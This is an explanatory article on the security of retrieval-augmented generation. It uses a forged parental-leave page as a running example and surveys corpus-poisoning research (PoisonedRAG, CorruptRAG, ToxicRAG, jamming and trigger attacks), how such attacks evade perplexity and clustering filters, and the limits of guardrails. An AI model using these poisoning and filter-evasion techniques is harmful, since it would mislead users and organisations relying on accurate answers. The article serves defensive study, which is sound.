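# Monitoring Retrieval-Augmented Generation: How Retrieved Documents Make Language Model Applications Unsafe or Inaccurate, and What Checks Can Catch

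## How a RAG application works and what a prompt filter misses

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a large language model, which writes its answer from them. Companies use RAG for assistants that answer from internal handbooks and for search engines that reply in prose. It lets a model use facts that its training data lacked, and the application's owner can correct those facts by editing a document instead of retraining the model. But anyone who can edit the documents can change the answers, which is a security problem. Monitoring a RAG application means checking the text as it passes from the document store to the final answer, to detect when a document makes an answer wrong or unsafe.

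*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name and combined two kinds of memory. The "parametric" memory was the weights of BART-large, a language model with 400 million parameters. The "non-parametric" memory was a searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google, the combination gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best model that answered from its weights alone, which had 11 billion parameters. The paper also showed that replacing the stored text updates the model's answers.

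### One question through the pipeline

Suppose an employee asks their company's internal assistant, "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" The company grants 16 weeks, but one of the five pages the assistant retrieves is a forgery that lists 6.

Before users ask any questions, ingestion software collects the company's files (the corpus), extracts their text and splits it into chunks, short passages that the application can retrieve one at a time. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the manual for a commercial retrieval service, gives a default chunk length of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with 400 tokens shared between neighbouring chunks. OpenAI scheduled that interface to close on 26 August 2026, but *Vector Stores*, OpenAI's reference for its document storage, lists the same defaults. Because of this overlap, most sentences fall into two chunks, so a single forged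 sentence can appear twice in the results.

An encoder, which is itself a neural network, then turns each chunk into an embedding: a list of numbers, 256 of them by default in the OpenAI service, arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When the employee's question arrives, an encoder does the same to the question. The retriever, the component that ranks the corpus against a query, compares the lists. *Optimizing Test-Time Query Representations for Dense Retrieval* (2022) sets out the usual formula, here with $x$ for the question and $z$ for a chunk:

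$$\text{sim}(x, z) = E_q(x)^{\top} E_c(z)$$

$E_q$ and $E_c$ are the encoders for questions and chunks. The product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If both lists have length one as vectors, the score equals the cosine of the angle between them, as *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) notes. The retriever sorts the corpus $\mathcal{C}$ by this score and keeps the $k$ highest:

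$$\{z_1, \dots, z_k\} = \text{top-}k_{\,z \in \mathcal{C}}\ \text{sim}(x, z)$$

Neither formula measures whether a text is true, who wrote it or when it was written. The forged page is about parental leave, so it can score as high as the genuine one.

Commercial services add steps to this basic process. OpenAI's file search rewrites the question, splits complicated questions into several searches, runs a keyword search alongside the embedding search, and reranks the results. It then passes up to 20 chunks to the model. The default minimum score is zero, so weakly relevant text can be included. In the parental-leave example, $k$ is 5, and the five retrieved pages are the official policy (16 weeks), the forgery (6 weeks), a guide to filing a leave request, a page on returning to work, and a page on sick leave.

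Next the application assembles the context: all the text the model reads before answering, which comprises the developer's instructions, the question and the retrieved documents. In the simplest design a template joins them into one long string. Writing $s$ for the developer's instructions and $\theta$ for the model's weights, the answer $y$ is a draw from

$$y \sim p_{\theta}(y \mid s, x, z_1, \dots, z_k)$$

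The model produces $y$ one token at a time, and the application delivers it, often with links to the files it came from. Sometimes no person reads the answer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes applications that put a model's output directly into a web page or build a command from it without human supervision.

The original system of 2020 handled the documents differently, and its formula makes the influence of a single page easier to see. In one of their two versions, Lewis and colleagues ran the model on each retrieved document separately and averaged the results, weighting each document by its retrieval score:

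$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_{\eta}(z \mid x) \prod_{i} p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1}), \qquad p_{\eta}(z \mid x) \propto \exp(\text{sim}(x, z))$$

Suppose only the policy and the forgery are retrieved, and the forgery scores higher by 0.5. The policy then gets a weight of 0.38 and the forgery 0.62. If the model copies the figure from the page it is given 95% of the time, the small lead in score gives the forgery's "6 weeks" a probability of about 0.59, against about 0.36 for the policy's "16 weeks". When all five pages are in one context, there are no such weights to inspect, and the model's internal workings determine which of two contradictory pages prevails.

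### What a filter on the question reads

Many developers protect an application with a guardrail, a separate classifier that labels a question or an answer safe or unsafe. A well-known example is Llama Guard, a family of Llama language models fine-tuned for this job. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) tests three generations of it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the manual for a guardrail library, lists five places for these checks: the user's input, the retrieved documents, the flow of the conversation, calls to other software, and the output. NVIDIA says input and output checks are the most common.

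An input check finds nothing wrong with the employee's question, which is harmless and identical whether or not the forged page exists. The retrieved text is 4,000 tokens long (five chunks of 800) and the question is roughly ten, so a filter on the question inspects only about 0.25% of the model's input.

An output check does little better here, because "You are entitled to 6 weeks" contains no threat, insult or dangerous instruction. Even a groundedness check, which tests whether the retrieved documents support each claim in the answer, can pass it because the forged page supports it.

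An input filter is designed to catch attacks by the person typing. NIST describes attacks by a third party who can modify documents or web pages that the model will take in at run time, an ability it calls resource control. These attacks often harm the user. Microsoft's commercial filter, Prompt Shields, has separate checks for attacks in the user's prompt and attacks in third-party documents, emails and web pages. A developer who switches on only the first check leaves the retrieved text unexamined. The second would probably not catch the forged leave page either, since it looks for hidden instructions and the page contains only a wrong number.

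### Who can write to the corpus

This exposure depends on who can write to the corpus, which is usually more people than the owner realizes. In a typical company the personnel department maintains the leave policy, but any employee with a wiki account may be able to create a page alongside it. If the assistant also searches email or support tickets, anyone who can send the company a message can add text to the corpus. Staff upload PDF files written by suppliers. An assistant that searches the web draws on pages by authors the company doesn't know. Administrators and ingestion software can alter the whole corpus, and so can an intruder who takes over one of their accounts.

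Users also add documents. OpenAI's service lets them attach files to a conversation and then searches those files together with the company's own. Some assistants also store notes from past conversations and retrieve them later, so a user can influence future answers.

People with write access don't necessarily have authority over the subject they write about. For example, three people may have the authority to set the parental-leave policy, while two thousand can publish a page about it that the retriever will rank next to the official one.

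### Harms and causes

NIST sorts attackers' aims by the property they damage. Attacks on integrity make the system give answers that serve the attacker. Attacks on availability stop it from being useful, for instance by making it refuse requests. Attacks on privacy extract information that the attacker has no right to see. NIST adds a fourth aim, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions on what a model will produce. For a RAG application, misuse falls under harmful answers.

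None of these harms needs an attacker. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language model applications, covers unintentional as well as intentional actions. The category is still on the 2026 list, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports. Documents go out of date, and models make mistakes with good documents. The company assistant could fail in any of these ways:

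| Cause | Wrong or harmful answer | Refusal to answer | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | A forged page gives 6 weeks and the assistant repeats it | A planted page makes the assistant decline all questions about leave | A crafted question draws out a colleague's medical note |
| Error or staleness in the documents | An old handbook still gives 6 weeks | The policy page vanished when the company moved its files | Someone left a salary file in an open folder |
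| Model error | The model copies 16 as 6 | The model mistakes a question about leave after a miscarriage for a request for medical advice | The model adds a private detail that nobody asked for |

The employee reads the same sentence in all three cases of the first column, but the repairs differ. A forged page calls for removing it and finding out who wrote it, while a stale handbook needs updating. A copying error calls for a check on the answer, because cleaning the corpus would not fix it. Models can also answer from their weights without using the documents. The system of Lewis and colleagues got 11.8% of Natural Questions right when none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. That is useful in a test of general knowledge, but a company assistant that answers from its weights may give another employer's leave policy.

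### Measuring a check

Suppose the company has 10,000 pages, 20 of them forged, and tests a document filter on them (a check that decides which retrieved documents may enter the context). Four measures describe how well such checks work and how much damage an attack does:

- Miss rate: the share of harmful items that a check lets through. If the filter stops 15 of the 20 forged pages, its miss rate is 5 in 20, or 25%.
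- False-positive rate: the share of harmless items that a check flags. If the filter flags 299 of the 9,980 genuine pages, the rate is 3%.
- Attack success rate: the share of attacked queries on which the attacker gets the intended result. If the attacker targets 50 questions about leave and the assistant answers "6 weeks" to 20 of them, the rate is 40%.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. If two forged pages score 0.9 and 0.6 and three genuine ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the forged page is ahead in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. A coin toss would get 0.5.

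Even a filter with low error rates can create a lot of wasted work when forged pages are rare. The filter in this example raises 314 alarms, of which 15 are real, so about 95% are false. A test set with equal numbers of forged and genuine pages would hide this problem. AUROC can also be misleading. Most detectors output a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which the filter blocks a page. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including those that would block half the corpus, so a detector with a good AUROC may still miss most forgeries at the threshold that is practical for a company to use.

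A filter's miss rate also differs from the application's attack success rate. A forged page that gets past the filter succeeds only if it ranks among the top $k$ and the model bases its answer on it rather than on the genuine policy.

A filter that reads only the question cannot detect a forged page in the corpus. If a test asks each question twice, once with a clean corpus and once with a forged page added, the filter receives the same text and gives the same score both times. Its AUROC on this test is therefore 0.5, however well it detects abusive prompts. At any threshold, it flags attacked questions as often as clean ones, so a false-positive rate of 3% means a miss rate of 97%.

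### Attacks and defences in the research literature

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 135 works from May 2020 to April 2026 by the point in the pipeline where each one first acts. Of these, 64 mainly present attacks, 56 defences and 15 evaluations. The survey distinguishes four attack surfaces and pairs each with a layer of defence.

| Attack surface | Attack papers | Matching defence layer | Defence papers |
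|---|---|---|---|
| S1: planting or editing documents before retrieval | 42 | L1: integrity of the corpus, provenance, repair | 4 |
| S2: manipulating the query, the ranking or the retriever | 5 | L2: hardening retrieval, filtering candidates | 12 |
| S3: exploiting the context after retrieval | 1 | L3: isolating documents, robust generation | 21 |
| S4: extracting private documents | 16 | L4: access control and privacy | 19 |

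The first row has the largest imbalance between attack and defence papers. Two thirds of the attack papers start in the corpus, but only four defence papers do. Two of the four keep a record of provenance (where a document came from, who could edit it and when it changed), and the other two trace a bad answer back to the passages that caused it.

However, the gap is narrower than the row suggests, because much of the work in L2 and L3 is also meant to stop planted documents, but after the retriever has picked them up. The count of one paper in S3 also understates the interest in hidden instructions. Xu and colleagues count each work once, at the first point where it acts, so they list an attack that plants a page with instructions in the corpus under S1.

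A second imbalance concerns what the attacker knows. Some attacks target a fixed set of questions known in advance. In others, the attacker wants to influence answers to many unknown questions, such as tilting every answer about parental leave however employees phrase the question, or tries to recover as much of an unknown corpus as possible. This broader aim appears in 31 of the 64 attack papers but only 2 of the 56 defence papers, and it is the focus of only one of the 15 evaluation papers. Both of those defences concern disclosure, so none primarily addresses false answers across unknown questions. Some of the other 54 may well work there too, but they were framed around known targets, and a company cannot list in advance every question its staff will ask.

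Xu and colleagues also describe a mismatch between many defences in L2 and L3 and recent attacks. The defences look for odd documents, such as those with garbled wording, weak support from other pages, or an unusual position among the embeddings. The attacks use fluent text that fits the corpus. The forged leave page would fit in too, since a competent forger copies the company's template and changes one number.

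Some caution is needed in reading the counts. A language model screened 8,262 records down to 552 eligible works, and experts then chose 132 of those and added three more. Different experts might have chosen a different mix, and Xu and colleagues present the numbers as evidence of structural patterns rather than exact measurements of the field. The survey also leaves out work on ordinary answer quality, so it is of little use for problems such as outdated handbooks and copying errors.

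Success rates from different papers are even harder to compare. For PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false passages written to be retrieved, the survey lists a success rate of 97% on Natural Questions. The attacker in that test knew each question beforehand and could insert five passages for it. Other papers in the survey assume the attacker knows less, or measure a shift in opinion instead of a wrong answer, and Xu and colleagues warn against ranking such figures. Few of the defence papers report testing against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

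## False documents written to be retrieved

The forged leave page is an example of corpus poisoning, which means adding or editing documents so that an application gives an answer the attacker chose, or no answer. The attacker does not change the question, the model or the developer's instructions. Published success rates for these attacks range from 0% to 100%. Much of the variation depends on how many documents the attacker may add, which model wrote them, and how many correct documents the corpus already holds.

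### Two conditions for success

A poisoned document works only if the retriever picks it and the model then repeats its claim. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. With $\mathcal{P}$ for the documents the attacker adds and $z'$ for one of them, the retrieval condition is

$$z' \in \text{top-}k_{\,z \in \mathcal{C} \cup \mathcal{P}}\ \text{sim}(x, z)$$

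To get one forged document into the context, an attacker only has to make it score higher than the lowest-scoring of the $k$ genuine documents that the retriever would otherwise return. Suppose that in the clean corpus the five best pages for the parental-leave question score 0.82 (the official policy), 0.74 (filing a request), 0.70 (returning to work), 0.66 (sick leave) and 0.61 (public holidays). A forged page that scores 0.62 replaces the page on public holidays in the context, even though it ranks below the policy.

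The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer, $a^*$, after reading the forged page. Zou and colleagues check this with a simplified test in which the forgery is the only document in the context:

$$\text{LLM}(x, \{z'\}) = a^*$$

Attackers can run this test on a model of their own, since it doesn't involve the company's corpus. But passing it does not guarantee success. A model that answers "6 weeks" from the forgery alone may still answer "16 weeks" when it also reads the policy. For a single planted document, the chance of success is therefore

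$$P(\text{success}) = P(z' \text{ retrieved}) \times P(y \text{ states } a^* \mid z' \text{ retrieved})$$

If the forged page enters the context for 90% of the ways employees phrase the question, and the model repeats its figure in 60% of those cases, the attack succeeds 54% of the time.

The two conditions can conflict. Text that closely resembles the question ranks high but may contain no false claim, while a plain false statement may rank too low to be retrieved. Attackers therefore write one part of the document for the retriever and another for the model. Zou and colleagues tested each part alone on Natural Questions. When planted texts matched the question but made no claim, they filled the whole context, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts optimised only to steer the model never reached the context, and the model gave the attacker's answer 2% of the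 time.

Plain false statements, with nothing added for the retriever, did much better. With five statements supporting each wrong answer, they succeeded on 69% of questions from Natural Questions and on every question from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from more than one page. Several pages that repeat an honest mistake could mislead an application in the same way.

### PoisonedRAG: five passages for each question

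In the main experiments, Zou and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the question in advance but cannot read the corpus or query the application's model. In the "black-box" version, the attacker also has no access to the retriever. In the "white-box" version, the attacker has the retriever's weights, which is realistic when a company uses a retriever that anyone can download.

They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three collections: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, which consists of Bing search queries. Each collection's corpus held between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages. For each question, GPT-4 picked a wrong answer and wrote five passages of about 30 words to support it. The application retrieved five passages per question.

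With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the targets from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across eight language models, the success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Knowing the retriever's weights helped the attacker little, because passages written without them already reached the context almost every time. The attack still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets when the application searched a larger corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The attacker also didn't need the exact wording of the question. When GPT-4 rephrased the Natural Questions targets before retrieval, the success rate fell only to 87%.

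However, the 97% success rate comes from a test in which, on average, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted. The attacker planted five passages for each question, and the system retrieved only five. When Zou and colleagues varied the mixture, the attack succeeded most often with more than three planted passages in the context and less often when most were genuine. Retrieving more than five passages, which adds genuine text, also lowered the success rate.

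The scoring method matters less. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output, so an output that mentioned the answer only to reject it would also count. When they read the outputs themselves, the success rate on Natural Questions was 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4, and 98% instead of 97% for PaLM 2.

### Why a later benchmark found 62% instead of 97%

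*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAG Security Bench, a common test that covers 13 attacks, seven defences and 15 datasets. Seven of the attacks try to make the system give an answer the attacker has chosen, three try to make it refuse to answer, and three try to make it refuse whenever the question contains a trigger. The datasets are five question collections, each in its original form and in two versions with extra correct passages.

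The tests used 100 questions per collection for each kind of attack, leaving out any question to which the application already gave the attacker's answer. The retriever returned five passages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the answers and judged whether each attack had succeeded.

In this test, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 62% of Natural Questions. It reached 81% on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, 65% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and 91% on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

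The figure on Natural Questions is lower mainly because a weaker model wrote the planted passages. Zou and colleagues used GPT-4, while the benchmark used GPT-4o-mini, which often failed to produce a passage that passed the single-document test even after the maximum number of attempts. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the passages and still used GPT-4o-mini to answer, the success rate rose to 84%. Retrieval doesn't explain the lower figure, since planted passages reached the context as often as in the original study.

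They chose the weaker writer partly for its price. They estimated that running the attack on one dataset cost about $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $390 with GPT-4. Over 100 questions, GPT-4 would cost about $4 per question, which would hardly deter someone who wants to falsify one answer. The 62% therefore partly reflects the benchmark's budget, and a company should not treat it as the most an attacker could achieve.

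The choice of model to write the passages doesn't explain the whole difference. When GPT-4 both wrote the passages and answered the questions, the benchmark's rate was 80%, still below the 92% that Zou and colleagues found by hand for the same pairing. The two studies used different questions and judges, and either could contribute to the gap. The similarity formula is a less likely cause. The benchmark used the cosine and the original study used the unnormalised dot product, but Zou and colleagues tried both and got 99% with the cosine and 97% with the dot product.

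### One document instead of five

Five pages that all support the same false figure are easier to notice than one, and some attackers get only one chance to add a page. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how much genuine text a single forgery would have to overcome. They ran 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset through an application that nobody had attacked. For most questions, fewer than three of the five retrieved passages supported the correct answer. One forgery often won't outnumber those passages, as five easily would.

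Their attack, CorruptRAG, makes up for planting only one document by discrediting the correct answer. The document presents the correct answer as out of date and the false one as current, because language models tend to favour information that appears recent. In the leave example, it would describe 16 weeks as a former policy. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can often get it by asking the application. One version of the attack uses fixed wording, and the other has a language model rewrite the document as ordinary prose so that it can also affect answers to related questions that the attacker did not target.

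In RAG Security Bench, the rewritten version succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions, and on 50% after the experimenters added five correct passages per question. Those rates probably reflect more than one planted document per question. The benchmark reports an F1 score, which combines the share of the context that is planted text with the share of planted documents that the retriever found. With one planted document and a context that holds five documents, F1 cannot exceed 0.33. The reported scores are 0.95 on Natural Questions and 1.00 on HotpotQA, which are possible only with five planted documents per question. The benchmark is also not an independent check on CorruptRAG, because the two papers share five authors.

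Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, did limit every attack to one document per question. Their documents tell a longer story than CorruptRAG's. They acknowledge the old answer, describe invented events that overturned it, and credit the new answer to several authorities. The attack succeeded on 86–91% of questions in Natural Questions, 74–80% in HotpotQA and 61–63% in MS-MARCO, depending on which of four language models answered. Its success rate was 0 to 11 percentage points higher than that of the best competing single-document attack.

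These rates come from very small corpora. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues kept only the 115 to 127 genuine passages linked to the 100 target questions and added 100 forgeries. Nearly half the corpus was false, and a typical question had only one genuine passage to support the correct answer. The HotpotQA corpus had 200 genuine passages, and the MS-MARCO corpus had 9,139. The attack was least successful on the largest corpus, although the collections differ in other ways too. The answering models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The experiment shows that one forged document can override one or two genuine ones, but it is weak evidence about an application that searches millions of passages with a stronger model.

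### Jamming documents and trigger words

Some attackers want the application to stop answering. A "jamming" document leads the model to reply that it doesn't know or cannot help. This reply is hard to recognise as an attack because it contains no false claim to check and looks like ordinary caution. An employee who asks about leave and gets this reply may conclude that the company has no leave policy.

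Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested three ways of writing these documents. The first is to include an explicit instruction to refuse. The second is to have a language model write text intended to make a model decline to answer. The third is to revise a draft repeatedly to bring the application's reply closer to a refusal, which requires the attacker to be able to query the application. On Natural Questions, the three methods caused refusals in 85%, 87% and 59% of cases respectively.

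All the attacks so far require the attacker to know the question. Trigger attacks require only a word or phrase that it will contain. An attacker might pick "adoption", so that the assistant refuses every question about adoption leave and answers all others normally. To achieve this, the planted document's embedding must be close to those of questions with the trigger and far from those of other questions. The three trigger attacks in the benchmark adjust the document using the retriever's weights, so the attacker needs access to them. If $\pi_t$ is the range of questions that contain the trigger $t$, the attacker tries to maximise

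$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_t}\left[\,\mathbb{1}(\text{the application refuses to answer } x)\,\right]$$

which is the expected share of those questions that go unanswered.

Refusal rates varied widely between attacks. AgentPoison, an attack designed for the stored memory of AI agents, caused refusals in 99% of cases on Natural Questions. But it also optimises the trigger, so it works only if users type the string it produces. BadRAG and Phantom use a trigger fixed in advance, which could be an ordinary word, and caused refusals in only 35% and 0% of cases, respectively.

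The weak results for BadRAG and Phantom seem to come from the similarity formula. The product of two embeddings depends on their lengths as well as on the angle $\alpha$ between them:

$$E_q(x)^{\top} E_c(z) = \lVert E_q(x) \rVert \, \lVert E_c(z) \rVert \cos \alpha$$

When a retriever scores documents by dot product, an attacker who can lengthen a document's embedding raises its score for every question whose embedding points in roughly the same direction. Cosine similarity removes this advantage by dividing out the lengths. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues switched from cosine similarity to the dot product, BadRAG's success rate rose to 81% and Phantom's to 97%. A company can therefore be much more exposed to these two attacks because of the similarity measure its retriever uses.

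Other attacks work without a trigger. Xu and colleagues describe methods that tune a planted document against a sample of likely questions, so that it ranks well for other questions on the same subject. Some of these attacks are meant to shift the opinion an answer expresses, for instance towards one side of a public controversy, so there may be no single false fact to check.

### When correct documents protect the answer

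To measure the effect of redundancy, Zhang, Xin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write extra passages that supported the correct answer to each targeted question. They added five per question in the medium version of each dataset and 30 in the large version. The table gives their results for seven of the 13 attacks on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Aim | What the attacker must know | Success, original corpus | Success, five correct passages added |
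|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Chosen answer | The question | 62% | 11% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Chosen answer | The question and the retriever's weights | 64% | 15% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | Chosen answer | The question and its correct answer | 88% | 50% |
| Jamming text by a language model | Refusal | The question | 87% | 5% |
| AgentPoison | Refusal on a trigger | The corpus and the retriever's weights | 99% | 5% |
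| BadRAG | Refusal on a trigger | The retriever's weights | 35% | 1% |
| Phantom | Refusal on a trigger | The retriever's weights | 0% | 0% |

With 30 added passages, black-box PoisonedRAG fell to 3% and the rewritten CorruptRAG to 20%.

Correct passages take up space in the context that forgeries would otherwise fill, and they give the model evidence against any forgeries that remain. The second effect appears to be large. In the medium version, black-box PoisonedRAG still filled about 48% of the context on average but succeeded on only 11% of questions. CorruptRAG filled about 40% and succeeded on 50%, which suggests that when correct passages are also present, text written to discredit the correct answer is more effective than text that only asserts a false one.

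An attack with a low success rate can still stop the application from answering correctly. With five added passages and no attack, the application answered 98% of the questions correctly. Under the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, it answered 65% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 11%. The remaining 24% of answers were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted.

The benchmark also gave the defender advantages that a company lacks. The experimenters knew which 100 questions the attacker had chosen and wrote extra passages for those questions. They worded the passages to match the questions closely, so they ranked as easily as the forgeries. Genuine company documents rarely follow the wording of employees' questions, and a company can't write five extra passages for every question staff might ask.

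On many subjects, few documents give the correct answer. Even in the original Natural Questions corpus, which comes from Wikipedia, retrieval found only one passage that supported the correct answer for most questions. A niche subject may have one page or none. Companies often deliberately keep a policy on a single authoritative page, because copies go out of date. If an attacker plants five false pages about parental leave, they outnumber the correct page five to one, even if the company has thousands of pages on other subjects.

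New facts are harder still. Suppose the company raises parental leave from 16 weeks to 18. On the day of the announcement, one page gives the new figure and several older pages give the old one, so redundancy favours the wrong answer. A model that always followed the majority would reject the genuine announcement. A model that favours recent claims would accept it, but would also be vulnerable to a forgery in the style of CorruptRAG. The announcement and the forgery both state that the old figure no longer applies, so the retrieved text alone may not be enough to tell them apart, and someone has to check who published the page.

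Retrieving more documents isn't a reliable substitute. Zou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often once the application retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted. In the benchmark, however, most attacks on the original Natural Questions corpus remained effective no matter how many passages were retrieved, because the additional passages were mostly irrelevant. Retrieving more passages helps only if the corpus contains additional correct ones.

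### The subject of the corpus

The surrounding documents also affect how easily a forgery blends in. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) compared a computer security forum with a collection of Wikipedia articles. The attack used two documents, one mostly ordinary and the other containing harmful advice, such as how to switch off login checks. It succeeded only if both appeared together in the results for the target question and stayed out of the results for at least 70% of harmless questions.

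In nine trials on each corpus, the retriever returned both documents every time on Wikipedia and four times on the security forum. But on Wikipedia the documents also kept appearing for harmless questions, so none of the nine attacks met both requirements, compared with one on the forum. Thornton's explanation is that security terms are rare in an encyclopedia, so the planted pages turned up for any question that touched on security, while on the forum they were among thousands of similar pages. In a further 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, the retriever again returned both documents every time, but they were never hidden from harmless questions.

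This suggests that a forgery is easier to retrieve, but also easier to notice, when a company's corpus barely covers its subject, because fewer documents compete with it for retrieval and fewer help hide it. The evidence is thin. Thornton worked alone, used few trials and calls the comparison exploratory. Staying hidden also matters less to an attacker who only wants to falsify one answer.

In his larger test of 50 attacks on the security forum, both documents appeared in the top five results in 38% of cases when the retriever used embeddings alone. Adding keyword search reduced this to zero, because the attacker had tuned the documents only for embeddings. In a separate test on a smaller sample of the forum, attackers who tuned their documents for both kinds of search succeeded in 20–44% of cases.

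The choice of language model mattered too. Thornton placed the planted pair alongside five genuine documents and ran 15 scenarios on each of five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 passed on the harmful advice in 47% of scenarios and Meta's Llama 4 in 93%. The exact rates are uncertain with only 15 scenarios per model, but every model passed on the harmful advice at least once.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

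The experiments assume that the attacker has already added a document. To show that this is realistic, Zou and colleagues cite an earlier study that conservatively estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

AI search engines can help attackers choose where to place false content. Many of them link to the pages behind an answer, so an attacker can find out which pages the engine uses for a given question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues describe one such attack, *The RAG Paradox*, which places false content on web pages to influence the answers of systems that cite their sources. They left it out of their benchmark because their test applications search a fixed collection and do not cite web pages. The benchmark's results therefore apply less directly to AI search, where pages change all the time and the attacker can see how the answers change in response.

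Thornton tested a setting closer to a working system, using a corpus of 156,777 documents from a large network-security vendor's documentation. Planted documents that he had tuned for other corpora all failed. When he tuned them with the vendor's own embedding model, the retriever ranked them first or second every time. He tried only three scenarios, and this was a controlled study, not an attack by an outsider. The results suggest that a poisoned document written for one company may be useless against another, and that an attacker gains an advantage by learning which embedding model a company uses.

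## Screening retrieved documents before the model reads them

After the retriever has picked the forged leave page, a company can still use a document filter to remove it before the model reads it. Each kind of filter relies on a trait that forged documents are supposed to have, such as odd wording, close resemblance to one another, disagreement with other pages or an unlikely author, and misses forgeries without that trait. Many published tests report near-perfect detection, but Zhang, Xin and colleagues found in RAG Security Bench that detection-based defences had a negligible effect on optimised attacks. Two evaluations from October 2026 suggest that many of the good results depend on how the experimenters built the forgeries and how they counted successes.

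### Improbable wording

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a document $z$ with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model gave each token a probability of 1 in 20, on geometric average. Ordinary prose has a lower perplexity than strings of unrelated words. Operators typically set a threshold by measuring the perplexity of some genuine documents and blocking anything above their 99th percentile, which should give a false-positive rate of about 1%.

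The filter works only if forged text reads oddly. Some white-box attacks use the retriever's weights to search for tokens that raise a document's score, which often produces gibberish. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) found in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that perplexity caught such documents but could not separate readable forgeries from genuine text. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found considerable overlap between the perplexities of clean and malicious documents in *TrustRAG*. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRIS* that forgeries written by a language model are often more fluent than genuine web pages. The forged leave page differs from the official one by a single number, so the two would have almost the same perplexity.

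In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, an October 2026 preprint that compares filters on identical sets of documents, Kumar and Sahaym tested a perplexity filter on the PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions. The filter missed all of them despite a moderate AUROC of 0.773, because even the forgeries that scored above most genuine documents fell below its threshold. At a looser threshold that flagged 5% of genuine documents, it still missed 81% of the forgeries. The same method missed only 6% on a medical corpus, where Kumar and Sahaym generated the forgeries from templates. That text was easier to recognise than the text GPT-4 wrote for PoisonedRAG.

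### Groups of similar documents

An attacker who plants five documents for one question usually has one language model write all five in support of the same answer, so their embeddings lie close together. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 cases from three attacks and three question collections. In 896 of them, the planted documents were closer to one another than to the genuine documents.

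TrustRAG uses this pattern in the first of its two stages. It splits the retrieved embeddings into two groups with k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each document to the nearer group centre and recomputes the centres. It then removes a suspiciously tight group unless the documents in it have little word overlap, which suggests that the group mixes genuine documents with forgeries. It measures overlap with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

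With five planted passages per question, this stage reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 98% to 6% when Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, wrote the answers. With one planted passage, the rate fell only from 73% to 50% with Llama and from 39% to 35% with GPT-4o. A single planted passage has nothing to cluster with, so Zhou and colleagues leave it to TrustRAG's second stage. GuardRAG has a similar gap because it ignores groups of fewer than three documents. When the black-box version of PoisonedRAG planted five passages, GuardRAG removed 95–100% of those that the retriever returned, along with 3–10% of the genuine documents.

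*SeCon-RAG* (2025) clusters the whole corpus before retrieval instead of clustering the results for one question. With $\mu_i$ for the centre of cluster $c_i$ and $\tau$ for the threshold, it keeps

$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{kept}} = \bigcup_{i} \{\, z \in c_i : \text{sim}(E_c(z), \mu_i) \le \tau \,\}$$

The rule removes the documents closest to a cluster's centre, on the assumption that forgeries for the same question share phrasing or a template. A genuine page can also be close to a centre if it is typical of its subject.

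All these filters have trouble when genuine documents repeat each other. Company documents share templates, successive versions of a handbook differ by a few lines, and neighbouring chunks overlap by design. On a corpus of financial documents, Kumar and Sahaym found that TrustRAG's clustering stage flagged 66.5% of the genuine documents. A clustering filter may flag several correct passages about parental leave as a coordinated attack and remove the evidence that would help the model resist a forged one.

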